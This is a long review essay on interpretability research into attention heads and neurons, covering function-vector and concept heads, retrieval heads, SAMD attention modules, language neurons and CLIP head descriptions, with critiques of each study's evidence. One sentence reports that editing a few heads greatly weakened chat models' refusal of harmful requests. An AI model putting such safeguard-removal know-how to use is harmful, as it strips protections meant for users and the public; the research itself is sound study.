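The two rankings had mostly different heads at the top. In Llama 3.1 70B, they shared no heads in the top 20 and one in the top 50. Two random sets of 50 from that model's 5,120 heads would share 0.5 on average, so one shared head is close to chance. The separation was weaker in the smaller models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rankings shared one head in the top 20 but 12 in the top 50, compared with about 2.4 expected by chance. So even where the highest-ranked heads differ, some heads slightly further down can rank high on both lists.

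Opiełka and colleagues added up the outputs of the top heads in each ranking. They call the sum for the second ranking a "concept vector", although they build it from selected heads instead of averaging the whole residual stream. For a given concept, the function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. Function vectors from the same question type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even across different concepts. Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept, but they still carried some information about format, as their average similarity within a question type was 0.55.

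The function vectors still grouped by format when Opiełka and colleagues had the model answer multiple-choice questions with the word itself instead of a letter, so the letter answers can't be the only reason the vectors differ. To test whether patching within a single format had favoured heads tied to that format, they also inserted outputs from prompts in one format into prompts in another. The new top five causal heads included between one and four of the original five, and none of the top five concept heads.

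### Steering with the two vectors

The difference appears when the vectors are used to change a model's output. Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts with three examples of one concept followed by two of English-French translation. After three antonym pairs, two translations and the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B favoured French, giving 49% probability to "sa", the beginning of "salé", and only 2% to "sweet". They then added antonym vectors taken from each of the three formats. The table shows the tokens that gained the most probability, in percentage points.

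| Format the vector came from | Vector from causal heads | Vector from concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The French tokens are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", so the function vector from French prompts produced an antonym in the wrong language. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts produced the bracket that comes before an answer letter. The concept vector promoted "sweet" every time.

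This is a single word, and Opiełka and colleagues had tuned the strength of the vectors and the number of heads on antonym prompts. Across all concepts, the pattern was similar but less clean. Function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched but often lost them when the formats differed, especially with multiple-choice vectors. Concept vectors had smaller effects that varied less with the format. In another test, concept vectors from English antonym prompts made the model give Spanish antonyms when the rest of the prompt was in Spanish, which is good evidence that they carry "antonym" without "English".

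Concept vectors did almost nothing in prompts without examples, whereas function vectors can make a model perform a task even without them. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that concept vectors can only strengthen a task that the prompt already contains. The causal heads work better for making a model perform a task in a known format. The concept heads are more useful for finding out whether the model treats two differently worded prompts as the same task, or for shifting it between tasks when the format may vary.

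It is unclear why a model would have both kinds of head. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads might detect the task and the causal heads carry it out, or that the concept heads might be a backup. They looked only for heads that represent all seven concepts, so they could have missed heads devoted to a single concept.

### Do other studies find the same gap?

By contrast, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, seem to find a stable representation that does drive the answer. Their main task asks the model for the word that matches a description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". They identified a *subspace*, a limited set of directions in the residual stream, in the middle and late layers of Llama 3.1 70B. The relations between concepts in this subspace stayed much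 the same across layers and sets of examples.

They then corrupted the descriptions in the examples and restored only the part of the stream in this subspace. At the best layer, this recovered about 91% of the log-probability that the right word had lost. When they corrupted the final description instead, restoring the same part recovered 98%. Deleting the subspace at the most sensitive layers lowered the log-probability by more than 1, which cuts the probability to less than 37% of its original value. The heads with significant causal effects in early and middle layers also wrote into the subspace more strongly than other heads.

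The two studies mean different things by stability. Xu and colleagues changed the examples but kept the format, and function vectors are also stable under that change. In their main task, the concept "moon" is the answer itself, whereas "antonym" is a relation that the model must apply to get the answer, so it is less surprising that a representation of "moon" affects the answer. Their results therefore don't show that a representation shared across formats drives the model's behaviour.

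*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, by Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), is a more direct check, although it comes partly from the same researchers. The team used a puzzle in which people or models complete a pattern such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. For 17 models, they ranked the heads separately by causal effect, by concept score, and by how closely the similarities among a head's outputs matched the similarities among human brain signals recorded during the puzzle. They then set the outputs of more and more heads to zero, in the order of each ranking, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from zeroing random heads.

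| Ranking | Largest loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Causal effect | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Similarity to brain signals | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

The order supports the earlier finding that the heads that best represent a concept are not the ones that matter most for the answer. But the concept heads clearly matter here, whereas patching found no effect for the top ones. This could be because patching tests whether one head can restore a task that the prompt no longer shows, while removal measures what the model loses without many of its heads when the prompt is intact. A head that only strengthens an existing task could fail the first test and still matter in the second. The size of the removals could also explain the difference, since 19.5% of the heads in Llama 3.1 70B is about 1,000, and these could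 include many that also rank highly for causal effect.

In every model, a head's resemblance to the brain, measured by its brain score, had almost no correlation with its causal effect. One group of brain-like heads attended to the odd element in the pattern, such as the single B, where people also tended to look. Removing heads with this attention profile did less damage on average than removing random heads, so attention to the right symbol doesn't show that the model uses it.

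### Retrieval heads

Function-vector heads use the prompt to identify the task. Other heads retrieve a specific piece of text from the prompt, which a model must do to answer a question about a long document. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call these *retrieval heads* in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*.

To find them, they hid a sentence (the "needle") in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answers. In one case, the sentence recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. A head copies a token if the position it attends to most is inside the needle and holds the same token that the model is generating. The head's score is

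retrieval score = (needle tokens that the head copies) / (all tokens in the needle)

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. In the version they published in 2025, only 3–6% of heads score above 0.1, their threshold for a retrieval head, and fewer than 1% score above 0.5. Chat training and training on longer texts left the set of retrieval heads largely unchanged.

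Wu and colleagues then masked heads to measure their causal effect. In a version of Llama 2 7B trained on long texts, accuracy on the needle test was 63.6% with the top 20 retrieval heads masked, compared with 94.7% with 20 random heads masked. The model still wrote fluently but gave made-up answers, such as recommending the beach. With only some of the retrieval heads masked, its answer could include the sandwich but leave out the park.

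Retrieval heads also matter when a model reasons step by step, because it has to look back at the question and its own earlier steps. When Wu and colleagues masked 100 retrieval heads in Mistral 7B, its accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell from 45.1% to 2.0%. Masking 100 random heads also lowered it, to 21.3%. Masking made little difference when the model had to answer immediately, but it solved only about 2.5% of the maths problems that way to begin with, so accuracy had little room to fall. Better evidence comes from a multiple-choice knowledge test, where accuracy without reasoning steps stayed between 54% and 57% whichever heads they masked. That fits the view that such answers come mostly from the model's weights.

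Wu and colleagues noticed that a few retrieval heads are always active, while others are active only for certain content. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked retrieval heads token by token. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads copied from the needle at a typical step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads did so at least once. Masking the heads active at each step ruined performance on the needle test, while masking the same number of top-ranked heads did much less damage. This comparison somewhat favors the active heads, because Lin and colleagues chose which ones to mask by first running the model to see which heads attended to the token it was about to produce.

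They also argue that the active heads don't simply come from a somewhat larger fixed pool. Their evidence is the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. The active heads had a similarity of 0.35 with the top 20 heads and 0.12 with the top 100. But if 13 heads are active, their similarity to a set of 100 can't exceed 0.13, even when the set contains all of them. A fixed list of 20 heads misses about a third of the active heads at a typical step, while the value of 0.12 suggests that a list of 100, a tenth of the model's heads, includes about 12 of the 13.

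How researchers score retrieval also affects which heads they find. A score based on exact copying misses heads that find a relevant passage without repeating its words. *DySCO* (2026) therefore scores heads by how much they attend from the question to the context in realistic tasks. According to *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, training on artificial long documents works less well than training on real data, but retrieval heads can account for the effects of both.

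## From a concept vector to a set of heads: French, reasoning and other concepts

The tests for function-vector heads and retrieval heads each suit one kind of prompt, so studying another concept requires a new test. In June 2025, Su and colleagues proposed *Scalable Attention Module Discovery* (SAMD), which uses a single formula for any concept that can be represented as a vector. SAMD ranks all the heads in a model by how closely their outputs align with the vector, and the top few form the concept's *attention module*. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026.

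### Three ways to get the vector

Su and colleagues obtain concept vectors from three sources:

- **Examples.** They take the usual difference between average residual streams, typically after the final layer and at the last token. If no good contrasting texts exist, they skip the subtraction.
- **A sparse autoencoder.** It approximates the stream x at one layer as b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i, where b and the directions d_i are fixed and only a few of the strengths f_i(x) are above zero for any given token. If f_i is high mainly on French text, d_i can serve as the vector for French.
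- **The output layer.** An image classifier has a fixed unembedding vector for each class, just as a language model has one for each token. This vector can stand for the class.

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without hand-picked examples, but someone has to work out what each direction represents. Su and colleagues knew of only one public set of interpreted directions. They left out "bravery" and "humor" because the effects would be hard to judge. Unembedding vectors have the clearest meaning but exist only for single tokens or classes.

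### From the vector to the heads

For a concept vector v, the score of a head h is its average cosine similarity with v over the example texts:

score(h) = mean of (a_h · v) / (|a_h| |v|)

Here a_h is the head's output at the chosen token. One forward pass per example is enough to score every head.

The researcher then keeps the K highest-scoring heads. Su and colleagues chose K by sorting the scores and looking for a sharp drop. This gave five heads each for French and reasoning, and three for an image class.

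To test the module, they multiply the outputs of its heads by a number s before adding them to the residual stream. Setting s to 0 removes these outputs, −1 reverses them, and values above 1 amplify them. The later layers then recompute from the changed residual stream, so this intervention measures a causal effect, unlike the score used to select the heads.

### Turning French off

Su and colleagues looked for the attention heads associated with French in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers of eight heads each. They took a vector for French from a sparse autoencoder and scored the heads on roughly 100 prompts that strongly activated it. The top five heads were all in layer 16 or later.

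They then asked the model 3,188 questions in French. It normally answered 85.35% of them in French, but only 1.66% with the five heads reversed. Steering with the autoencoder direction, at the best strength they could find, left 3.98% of answers in French. The difference is about 74 answers, so both methods work well, and the main advantage of reversing the heads is that it didn't require a search for the right strength. The comparison covers only the language of the replies, not whether the English answers were correct.

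This result shows that the heads can switch the language, but not that the model depends on them to keep it. The same limit applies to the result for the geography head that Yu and colleagues reversed. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) comes closer to testing that dependence, in a model that handles both images and text. Zeroing 16 "language heads" made the model fall back to English when the question was in German or French, but not when it was in Chinese, so some other part of the model must also carry the language for Chinese.

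Su and colleagues argue that the late position of their five heads supports the view that multilingual models "think" in English and translate near the end. The evidence is fairly weak, because an autoencoder learns its directions from the residual stream at one layer. If early layers represent French along a different direction, the cosine score would miss the heads that write along it.

Su and colleagues also tested three other concepts in the same model, with one prompt each. After they reversed the "San Francisco" heads, the model's list of five cities in California included New York City and London. They suspect that the "San Francisco" direction also covers related knowledge about California. After they reversed the "dog" heads, the model named the hummingbird as the animal best known for barking. Multiplying the heads' outputs by 10,000 generally made the model repeat the concept.

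Chat training barely changed the four modules. Of their 20 heads, 19 were the same in the base version of Gemma 2 2B, and the exception was in the module for "yelling". Su and colleagues see this as support for the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the idea that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities before chat training. But we wouldn't expect chat training to teach a model about dogs or San Francisco, so these concepts are a weak test of the hypothesis.

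### Reasoning, and classes of images

For reasoning, Su and colleagues averaged the stream over 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, without subtracting anything. The vector therefore represents whatever maths problems have in common, which surely includes numbers and a certain style of question, and may include reasoning. They amplified the top five heads by a factor of 1.4 in one model and 1.2 in the other.

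| | Normal accuracy | With the heads amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 84.61% | 85.44% |
| Gemma 7B, base version | 54.36% | 56.71% |

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so these gains are 11 and 31 extra correct answers. The 100 questions that defined the vector belong to the same test set, though Su and colleagues didn't use the answers. They also picked the two factors by trying several values. The same change to Llama lowered its score on one coding test by 1.8 percentage points, which they don't consider a significant loss, so by the same standard its gain of 0.83 points on maths isn't significant either.

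The June 2025 version of Su and colleagues' paper doesn't include a test with random heads, which would help show whether the gains depend on the heads they chose. Adjusting randomly chosen heads can also improve a benchmark score. In *Focusing on Language*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a separate strength for each of a small number of random heads in Mistral 7B, and the model's accuracy on English reading comprehension questions rose from 44.88% to 52.75%. Su and colleagues adjusted only one number, so they had much less freedom to raise the score, but their gains were also much smaller.

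The method also works on a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Su and colleagues scored the heads on 200 training images per class, at a special position that gathers information about the whole image. Three heads were enough for each class of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For "tabby cat", these heads were near the end of the model. Reversing a class's three heads reduced accuracy on that class to zero on average, while the model still classified most other images correctly.

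This result is less surprising than the one for French. For an image class, v is the class's unembedding vector, so a_h · v is the head's direct contribution to the class's score, apart from the final rescaling. Heads with a high cosine similarity therefore raise that score directly, and reversing them is bound to lower it. The definition of the French vector does not guarantee that reversing the heads will change the language of a whole reply.

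Su and colleagues also report that altering a small set of heads greatly weakened the tendency of chat models to refuse harmful requests.

### What the cosine score leaves out

Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the size of a head's output. Suppose the concept vector is (1, 0), one head writes (0.1, 0), and another writes (3, 4). The first head has a cosine similarity of 1. The second has a similarity of 3/5 = 0.6, because its output has length 5 and a component of 3 along the concept. SAMD ranks the first head higher, although the second adds thirty times as much of the concept to the residual stream. Flipping the sign of the first head's output would change the stream by 0.2 along the concept, while flipping the second's would change it by 6.

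The cosine still has the advantage of favouring heads that write little besides the concept. The second head also writes 4 units of something else, which reversing it would disturb. Selecting heads by cosine may be why Su and colleagues could reverse their modules without making the model incoherent. The alternative is to rank heads by a_h · v / |v|, the amount they write along the concept. Using both rankings would show whether they select the same heads, and whether any head in the module writes too little of the concept to matter.

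The score also misses heads that affect the concept through later layers, because it measures only what a head writes along v. The S-inhibition heads in the name task, for example, work by changing where other heads attend. It also leaves out heads that write strongly against the concept, which would score near −1 and rank at the bottom even though they could have a large effect on the output.

Su and colleagues acknowledge that their attribution is not causal and that a module could contain unnecessary heads or lack important ones. Opiełka and colleagues found that the heads that best represent a concept are mostly not the ones that drive the answer, which suggests that this risk is real. The scaling experiments reduce the risk for the module as a whole, but they don't show that these five heads work better than the next five. A random-head test matters less for French than for maths, because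 few random changes would make a model reply coherently in a different language. The June 2025 version also doesn't compare the modules with MLP neurons.

### An earlier search for truthfulness

In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues searched for an abstract concept, truth, in attention heads. They trained a probe on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, and selected the heads with the most accurate probes. As the model wrote an answer, they shifted the outputs of these heads in the direction associated with truth, which made its answers more truthful. Su and colleagues say they know of no earlier method that attributes arbitrary concepts to heads and then intervenes on them, but given this earlier study, their claim that there is "no directly comparable work" is too strong.

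Both methods rank every head by how well it represents a concept, select the best, and alter their outputs to change the model's behaviour. A probe needs labelled true and false answers, whereas SAMD can work with positive examples alone. Li and colleagues added a fixed vector to each selected head's output, while Su and colleagues scale the output. The probing method isn't limited to truthfulness, so Su and colleagues could have used it to choose heads for French or reasoning and compared the results, but the June 2025 version of their paper doesn't cite the method.

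Todd and colleagues' 2023 work on function vectors is also closely related, since they scored heads for many different tasks with one procedure and used the results to change the model's output. SAMD seems new in that the same simple score works for vectors from such different sources, including image classes.

### Searching for concepts in neurons

SAMD's score would not work well for MLP neurons. A neuron always writes along the same line, so its cosine similarity with a concept vector can change only in sign. A barely active neuron would score as high as a very active one with the same output direction.

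Kavuri and colleagues therefore use the concept vector differently in NEAT, their method for finding "concept neurons". They applied it to GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers. To find the neurons for hate, they:

1. average the final layer's output over all the tokens in each hateful comment, and then over all 2,000 comments
2. choose a list of words that express hate
3. feed the average into the model as if it were the starting vector of a single token
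4. set one neuron to zero, skip the later layers, and add up the absolute changes in the listed words' log-probabilities
5. repeat this for every neuron and keep the highest-scoring ones

One vector replaces 2,000 comments, so each neuron needs one test instead of 2,000. But the model never receives such an input in normal use, because the vector comes from the end of the network and enters at the beginning. The input also has only one position, so the attention heads can't attend to anything else. The results also depend heavily on the word list, because the score picks out neurons that affect those particular words.

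To test the top ten neurons for hate, Kavuri and colleagues set them to zero and measured the probability of the correct last token in ten hateful comments. The average was about 0.000005, compared with 0.100 for a method that selects neurons from a single sentence. A single comment on which the other method failed could account for nearly all of this 20,000-fold difference. The average log-probabilities were much closer, at −12.2 and −10.9.

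A probability of 0.000005 is also lower than the 0.00002 that would result if the model gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability. The ten neurons may therefore be important for predicting any text. Kavuri and colleagues report no test on harmless comments and no comparison with random neurons, so the experiment doesn't show that the neurons have much to do with hate. The ten test comments were also among the 2,000 used to define the concept.

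Their results for gender are more convincing. They built one vector from biographies of people in stereotypically male professions and another from biographies of people in stereotypically female professions. For each neuron, they subtracted its effect on words like "she" and "mother" from its effect on words like "he" and "father", or the reverse. Then they tested whether the model still gave more probability to words that matched the gender of the person in a biography.

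| | Correct for men | Correct for women |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| One "male" neuron removed | 69.2% | 98.6% |
| 11 "male" neurons removed | 5.0% | 99.2% |
| One "female" neuron removed | 97.6% | 13.9% |
| 11 "female" neurons removed | 96.5% | 2.9% |

Removing "male" neurons hurt only the predictions for men. However, both the score and the test use gendered words, so these neurons may just promote words like "he" or "she" rather than represent a stereotype about professions.

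A test with Indian stereotypes is harder to interpret. GPT-2 large preferred the stereotypical sentence in 61.3% of 561 pairs. Removing 11 "male" neurons lowered this to 50.3%, and removing 11 "female" ones lowered it to 50.1%. Kavuri and colleagues count 50% as unbiased, but a model that had become worse at judging sentences in general would also score close to 50%. The nearly identical results for "male" and "female" neurons would fit that explanation.

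### Neurons for a language

Languages are a good subject for comparing heads with neurons, because researchers have looked for both. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, searched for neurons that are active mainly in one or two languages. For each neuron, they measured how often its activation was above zero on Wikipedia text in each of seven languages. They divided these rates by their sum, so that they added up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

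H = −Σ_k q_k log q_k

where q_k is the neuron's share for language k. A neuron that is active only on French text has an entropy of 0. One that is equally active on French and Spanish and silent otherwise has log 2 ≈ 0.69, and one that is equally active in all seven has log 7 ≈ 1.95. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, after excluding those that were rarely active in every language.

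In Llama 2 70B, this selected about 23,000 of the 2.29 million neurons, including 6,082 for French and only 836 for English. Tang and colleagues then set the neurons for one language to zero, had the model answer open-ended questions in several languages, and asked GPT-4 to rate the answers from 1 to 10.

| Neurons set to zero | French answers | Spanish answers | Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|---|
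| None | 4.19 | 3.51 | 4.30 |
| Random | 4.22 | 3.35 | 4.18 |
| French | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.69 |
| Spanish | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.51 |
| Chinese | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.46 |

The neurons matter for the model's languages, but "French neurons" is a misleading name because removing the Spanish neurons damaged the French answers almost as much as removing the French ones did. The entropy score allows for this. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to each of them if its entropy is low enough.

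Some neurons may respond to the writing system instead of the language. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons overlap, which Tang and colleagues attribute to shared characters. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses the same score, and its title extends the claim to multilingual models in general.

The score can also miss neurons, because it depends only on whether an activation is above zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a neuron's activation may be above zero equally often in two languages but take clearly different values in each, so it compares the full distributions of activations instead. Other follow-up work, such as *Language Arithmetics* (2025) and *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025), still selects neurons by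 entropy and so has the same problems.

Like Su and colleagues' heads, the neurons can control the language of a reply. Llama 2 70B answered 73% of French questions in French, and 90% after Tang and colleagues raised the French neurons to their average activation on French text. For Indonesian, the figure rose from 40% to 99%.

### Heads for a language

Liu and colleagues looked for language heads in three models. They multiplied each head's output by a number m, which is normally 1. They then used the gradient of the model's prediction error to estimate how much worse the model would do on text in a given language if m were 0. This method is close to attribution patching with zero as the replacement value, but it counts only the cases in which the head seems to help, so a head that helps and hurts equally often still gets a positive score.

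They first set aside heads that ranked high for every language. In Aya 23 8B, a model built for 23 languages, these were about 1% of all heads, and disabling them lowered a measure of summary quality from 78.5 to 66.2. Disabling the same number of random heads lowered it only to 77.7. They then took the highest-scoring 2% of heads for each language, excluding these general ones, as its language-specific heads. Disabling the Vietnamese heads in Mistral 7B raised its perplexity on Vietnamese text from 5.14 to 8.91, while disabling random heads raised it only to 5.20.

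In one experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the models two texts in different languages that assigned Alice different professions, then asked in English what she does. The models tended to answer from the second text. Strengthening the heads for the first text's language, or disabling those for the second's, raised the share of answers based on the first text by about 10 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues also corrected the language of a model's replies. Mistral 7B wrote only 35% of its summaries of Vietnamese articles in Vietnamese, and disabling the 5% of its heads that scored highest for English raised this to 100%. They don't report the effect of disabling random heads on this task.

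The studies disagree about where in the model languages are handled:

| | Components | Main location |
|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | French heads, Gemma 2 2B | Layer 16 of 26 and later |
| Tang and colleagues | Language neurons, Llama 2 70B | First few and last few layers |
| Liu and colleagues | Language heads, three models | Lower layers |

Differences in scoring probably explain part of the disagreement. SAMD gives high scores to heads that write along the "French" direction, which favours heads that prepare French output. Liu and colleagues measure how much a head helps to predict text, which includes early heads that help the model read. Tang and colleagues find neurons in both the early and late layers, and explain this by the need to convert each language into a shared representation early on and back into words at the end. Scoring can't explain all of the disagreement, though,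 because *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) lists the English-specific heads of another multilingual model in layers 20 to 32.

### Have heads and neurons for a language been compared?

There doesn't seem to be a direct comparison of language heads and language neurons yet. Liu and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues but don't test the neurons. Both teams studied Mistral 7B and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, but Tang and colleagues disabled 1% of the neurons and Liu and colleagues disabled 2% of the heads, so their results don't show which kind of component matters more. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* comes close to a direct comparison because it patches both language heads and MLP blocks, but it treats each block as a unit instead of scoring its neurons.

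Researchers have made such comparisons for other concepts. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) removed attention units and MLP neurons associated with grammar. Removing both lowered accuracy on a grammar test by about 3 percentage points, and the attention units mattered slightly more. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) ranked heads and neurons for emotions such as anger and set the top ones in each layer to zero. The residual stream's projection onto an emotion vector fell sharply after the first two to four neurons per layer were zeroed, and zeroing up to 128 made little further difference. A few heads per layer accounted for a similarly large share of the effect. But this measure shows which components write the emotion to the stream, not which ones change the text.

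Testing heads and neurons separately could mislead, even with the same measure. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) measured how disabling heads, neurons, and both together affected a model's preference between two cultural identities. The effects were not fully independent, which suggests that the heads and neurons partly work through the same pathways. If French works the same way, a head and the neurons it activates could each get credit for the same effect, and adding their scores would count it twice.

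## Visual concepts in the heads of image and vision-language models

Photographs are convenient for studying concepts in attention heads because people can easily name and check properties such as colour, shape and place. Su and colleagues chose concepts, such as ImageNet classes, and found three heads for each. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, started from the heads instead and looked for words that describe each head's output.

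CLIP is a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors in a shared space, so that the vector for a photo of a dog is close to the vector for the text "An image of a dog". To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector with the vector for each class name and picks the closest.

### Describing CLIP's heads in words

CLIP's image network is a vision transformer that takes its result from one special position. A fixed matrix P converts the residual stream there into the shared space. Since the stream is a sum, the image's vector is one too, and the part that head h adds by reading position i is

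c_(i,h) = P A_i W_O W_V x_i

where A_i is the head's attention weight on that position. Summing over positions gives the contribution of a head, and summing over heads gives the contribution of a patch of the image. All these parts lie in the shared space, so their dot products with text vectors show which descriptions they match.

Gandelsman and colleagues first replaced the direct contributions of all MLP blocks with their averages over many images. In ViT-L, the CLIP model they examined most closely, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Accuracy also fell little when they replaced the direct contributions of every attention layer except the last four, but it fell drastically when they replaced those four as well. The MLP blocks could still be important, because later heads still received the blocks' real outputs.

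To describe the 64 heads in the last four layers, the researchers had ChatGPT write 3,498 short image descriptions. For each head, their algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Pick the description whose dot product with the head's output varies most from image to image.
2. Remove that direction from the head's outputs and from the remaining descriptions, so that near-synonyms don't fill the list.

Many heads matched a single property, but some did not:

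| Head in ViT-L | Some of its top descriptions | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" | Shape |
| Layer 22, head 11 | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph" | Colour |
| Layer 21, head 11 | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" | Place |
| Layer 23, head 10 | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" | Number |
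| Layer 20, head 10 | "A bowl", "Nostalgic pathways", "A laptop" | Unclear |

When Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each head's output that its 60 descriptions could express, accuracy was still 72.77%. This is weak evidence for the descriptions, because each of these heads can write in only 64 independent directions, and almost any 60 would cover most of them. The stronger evidence is that ChatGPT's descriptions gave higher accuracy than common words or random directions at every list length tested.

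The best evidence for the labels comes from Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photos of birds with land or water backgrounds. CLIP often misclassifies waterbirds on land because it relies on the background. Gandelsman and colleagues took the heads they had labelled as representing place and replaced their direct contributions with averages. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts. Removing the place heads raised it by only 11.9 points in a smaller CLIP model and 6.1 points in a larger one.

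Splitting a head's output by position provides another check. For one photo, the description that best matched a place head's output was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches that contributed most to the match showed the Eiffel Tower.

Some heads may lack a clear label because they represent several concepts at once. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) points out that CLIP has few heads compared with the number of concepts it could learn. The paper therefore splits each head's contribution further, by the neuron that the head reads, in a version of CLIP built on ResNet, an older type of image network.

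### Head Pursuit

A model that generates text has an unembedding vector for each token, but no separate text network that produces vectors for whole sentences. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) use the unembedding vectors to describe heads in language models and in vision-language models, which answer questions about images or write captions for them.

Geva and colleagues found "Marvel" in the stream at "Iron Man" with a technique known as the *logit lens*, which applies to one vector at a time. Head Pursuit works on many examples at once and treats the task as *sparse recovery*, the signal-processing problem of rebuilding a signal from a few known parts:

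H ≈ W D

Each row of H is the head's output on one example, averaged over the prompt's tokens or the image's patches. The rows of D are the unembedding vectors, and W holds the coefficients, which are zero for all but a few tokens. The algorithm picks the token whose vector has the largest sum of absolute dot products with the outputs. It then refits the coefficients of all the tokens chosen so far, subtracts the resulting approximation from H, and uses the remainder to pick the next token.

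The subtraction makes the lists less repetitive. For one head in Mistral 7B, the logit lens gives "American" twice, along with "Americans", "America" and "California". Head Pursuit gives "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English", which makes it much clearer that the head deals with nationality.

To rank heads for a concept, Basile and colleagues keep only the rows of D for a list of relevant words, such as colours, and calculate the fraction of the variation in each head's output that these words explain. This fraction doesn't depend on the size of the head's output, and neither does the cosine score in SAMD. But the fraction ignores sign, unlike the cosine, so a head that suppresses colour words could score as high as one that promotes them.

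They tested the ranking on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a vision-language model with 1,024 heads, by reversing the top heads or multiplying their outputs by five while the model wrote captions. The table shows how often words for each concept appeared, as a percentage of their normal frequency. The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, and their figures are medians over ten sets.

| | Colours | Sentiments | Quantities |
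|---|---|---|---|
| 8 selected heads reversed | 27% | 10% | 84% |
| 16 selected heads reversed | 18% | 10% | 10% |
| 16 random heads reversed | 115% | 132% | 103% |
| 16 selected heads amplified | 139% | 497% | 150% |
| 16 random heads amplified | 102% | 88% | 96% |

Eight heads are 0.8% of the total, so the claim that editing about 1% of heads can control a concept holds for colours and sentiments, but quantities need nearly twice as many. Reversing 16 heads removed only the word "pink" from the caption "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater". A standard measure of caption quality stayed at or above 83% of its normal value for all three concepts.

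These counts don't show whether the added words are correct. After the researchers amplified the quantity heads, a caption about two women walking dogs became "Three people walking two dogs on leashes".

The method also works for text alone. When Basile and colleagues reversed eight heads for country names in Mistral 7B, its answers to trivia questions worsened more when the correct answer was a country. Reversing heads chosen with the logit lens worsened answers equally whether or not the correct answer was a country. Reversing 32 heads for toxic words cut the number of toxic responses by 34% on one set of prompts and 51% on another. Toxic words that had not been used to select the heads also became less frequent.

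Basile and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the word list. In Gemma 3, the method selected heads for individual letters when the list included sentiment words that the tokenizer splits into pieces, so the team kept only single-token words.

### Heads that look at the right place

Researchers also select visual heads by their attention patterns rather than their outputs. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six comic panels and asked what was happening in each panel. They scored each of the model's 1,152 heads by how much attention it paid to the correct panel from the last token of the prompt. When they forced the top 100 heads to attend to a chosen panel, the model described that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. The same intervention on random heads failed.

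*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) looks for heads that link a description to the matching region of an image. When the researchers masked these heads, fewer than 5% of the total, the model still output a correctly formatted box but in the wrong place.

The two studies used different scores, tasks and tests, so it was unclear whether they had found the same heads. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, compared them on Qwen3-VL-8B with a general score:

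score(h) = mean over images of (1/|Q|) Σ_(i∈Q) Σ_(j∈T) A_ij

T is the set of tokens for the target region, and Q is the set of positions whose attention counts. Kadir and Sonntag varied three choices:

- The question asks about a panel's position ("the third panel from the left") or describes an object ("Find the truck").
- Q is the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question, or the tokens of the model's answer.
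- The images are comics or photographs.

With everything else fixed, two random halves of the same data shared 96–99 of their top 100 heads. Switching between comics and photographs kept a median of 84 heads, changing the type of question kept 55, and changing Q kept only 49. The top-scoring heads therefore depend heavily on the position from which the researcher measures attention.

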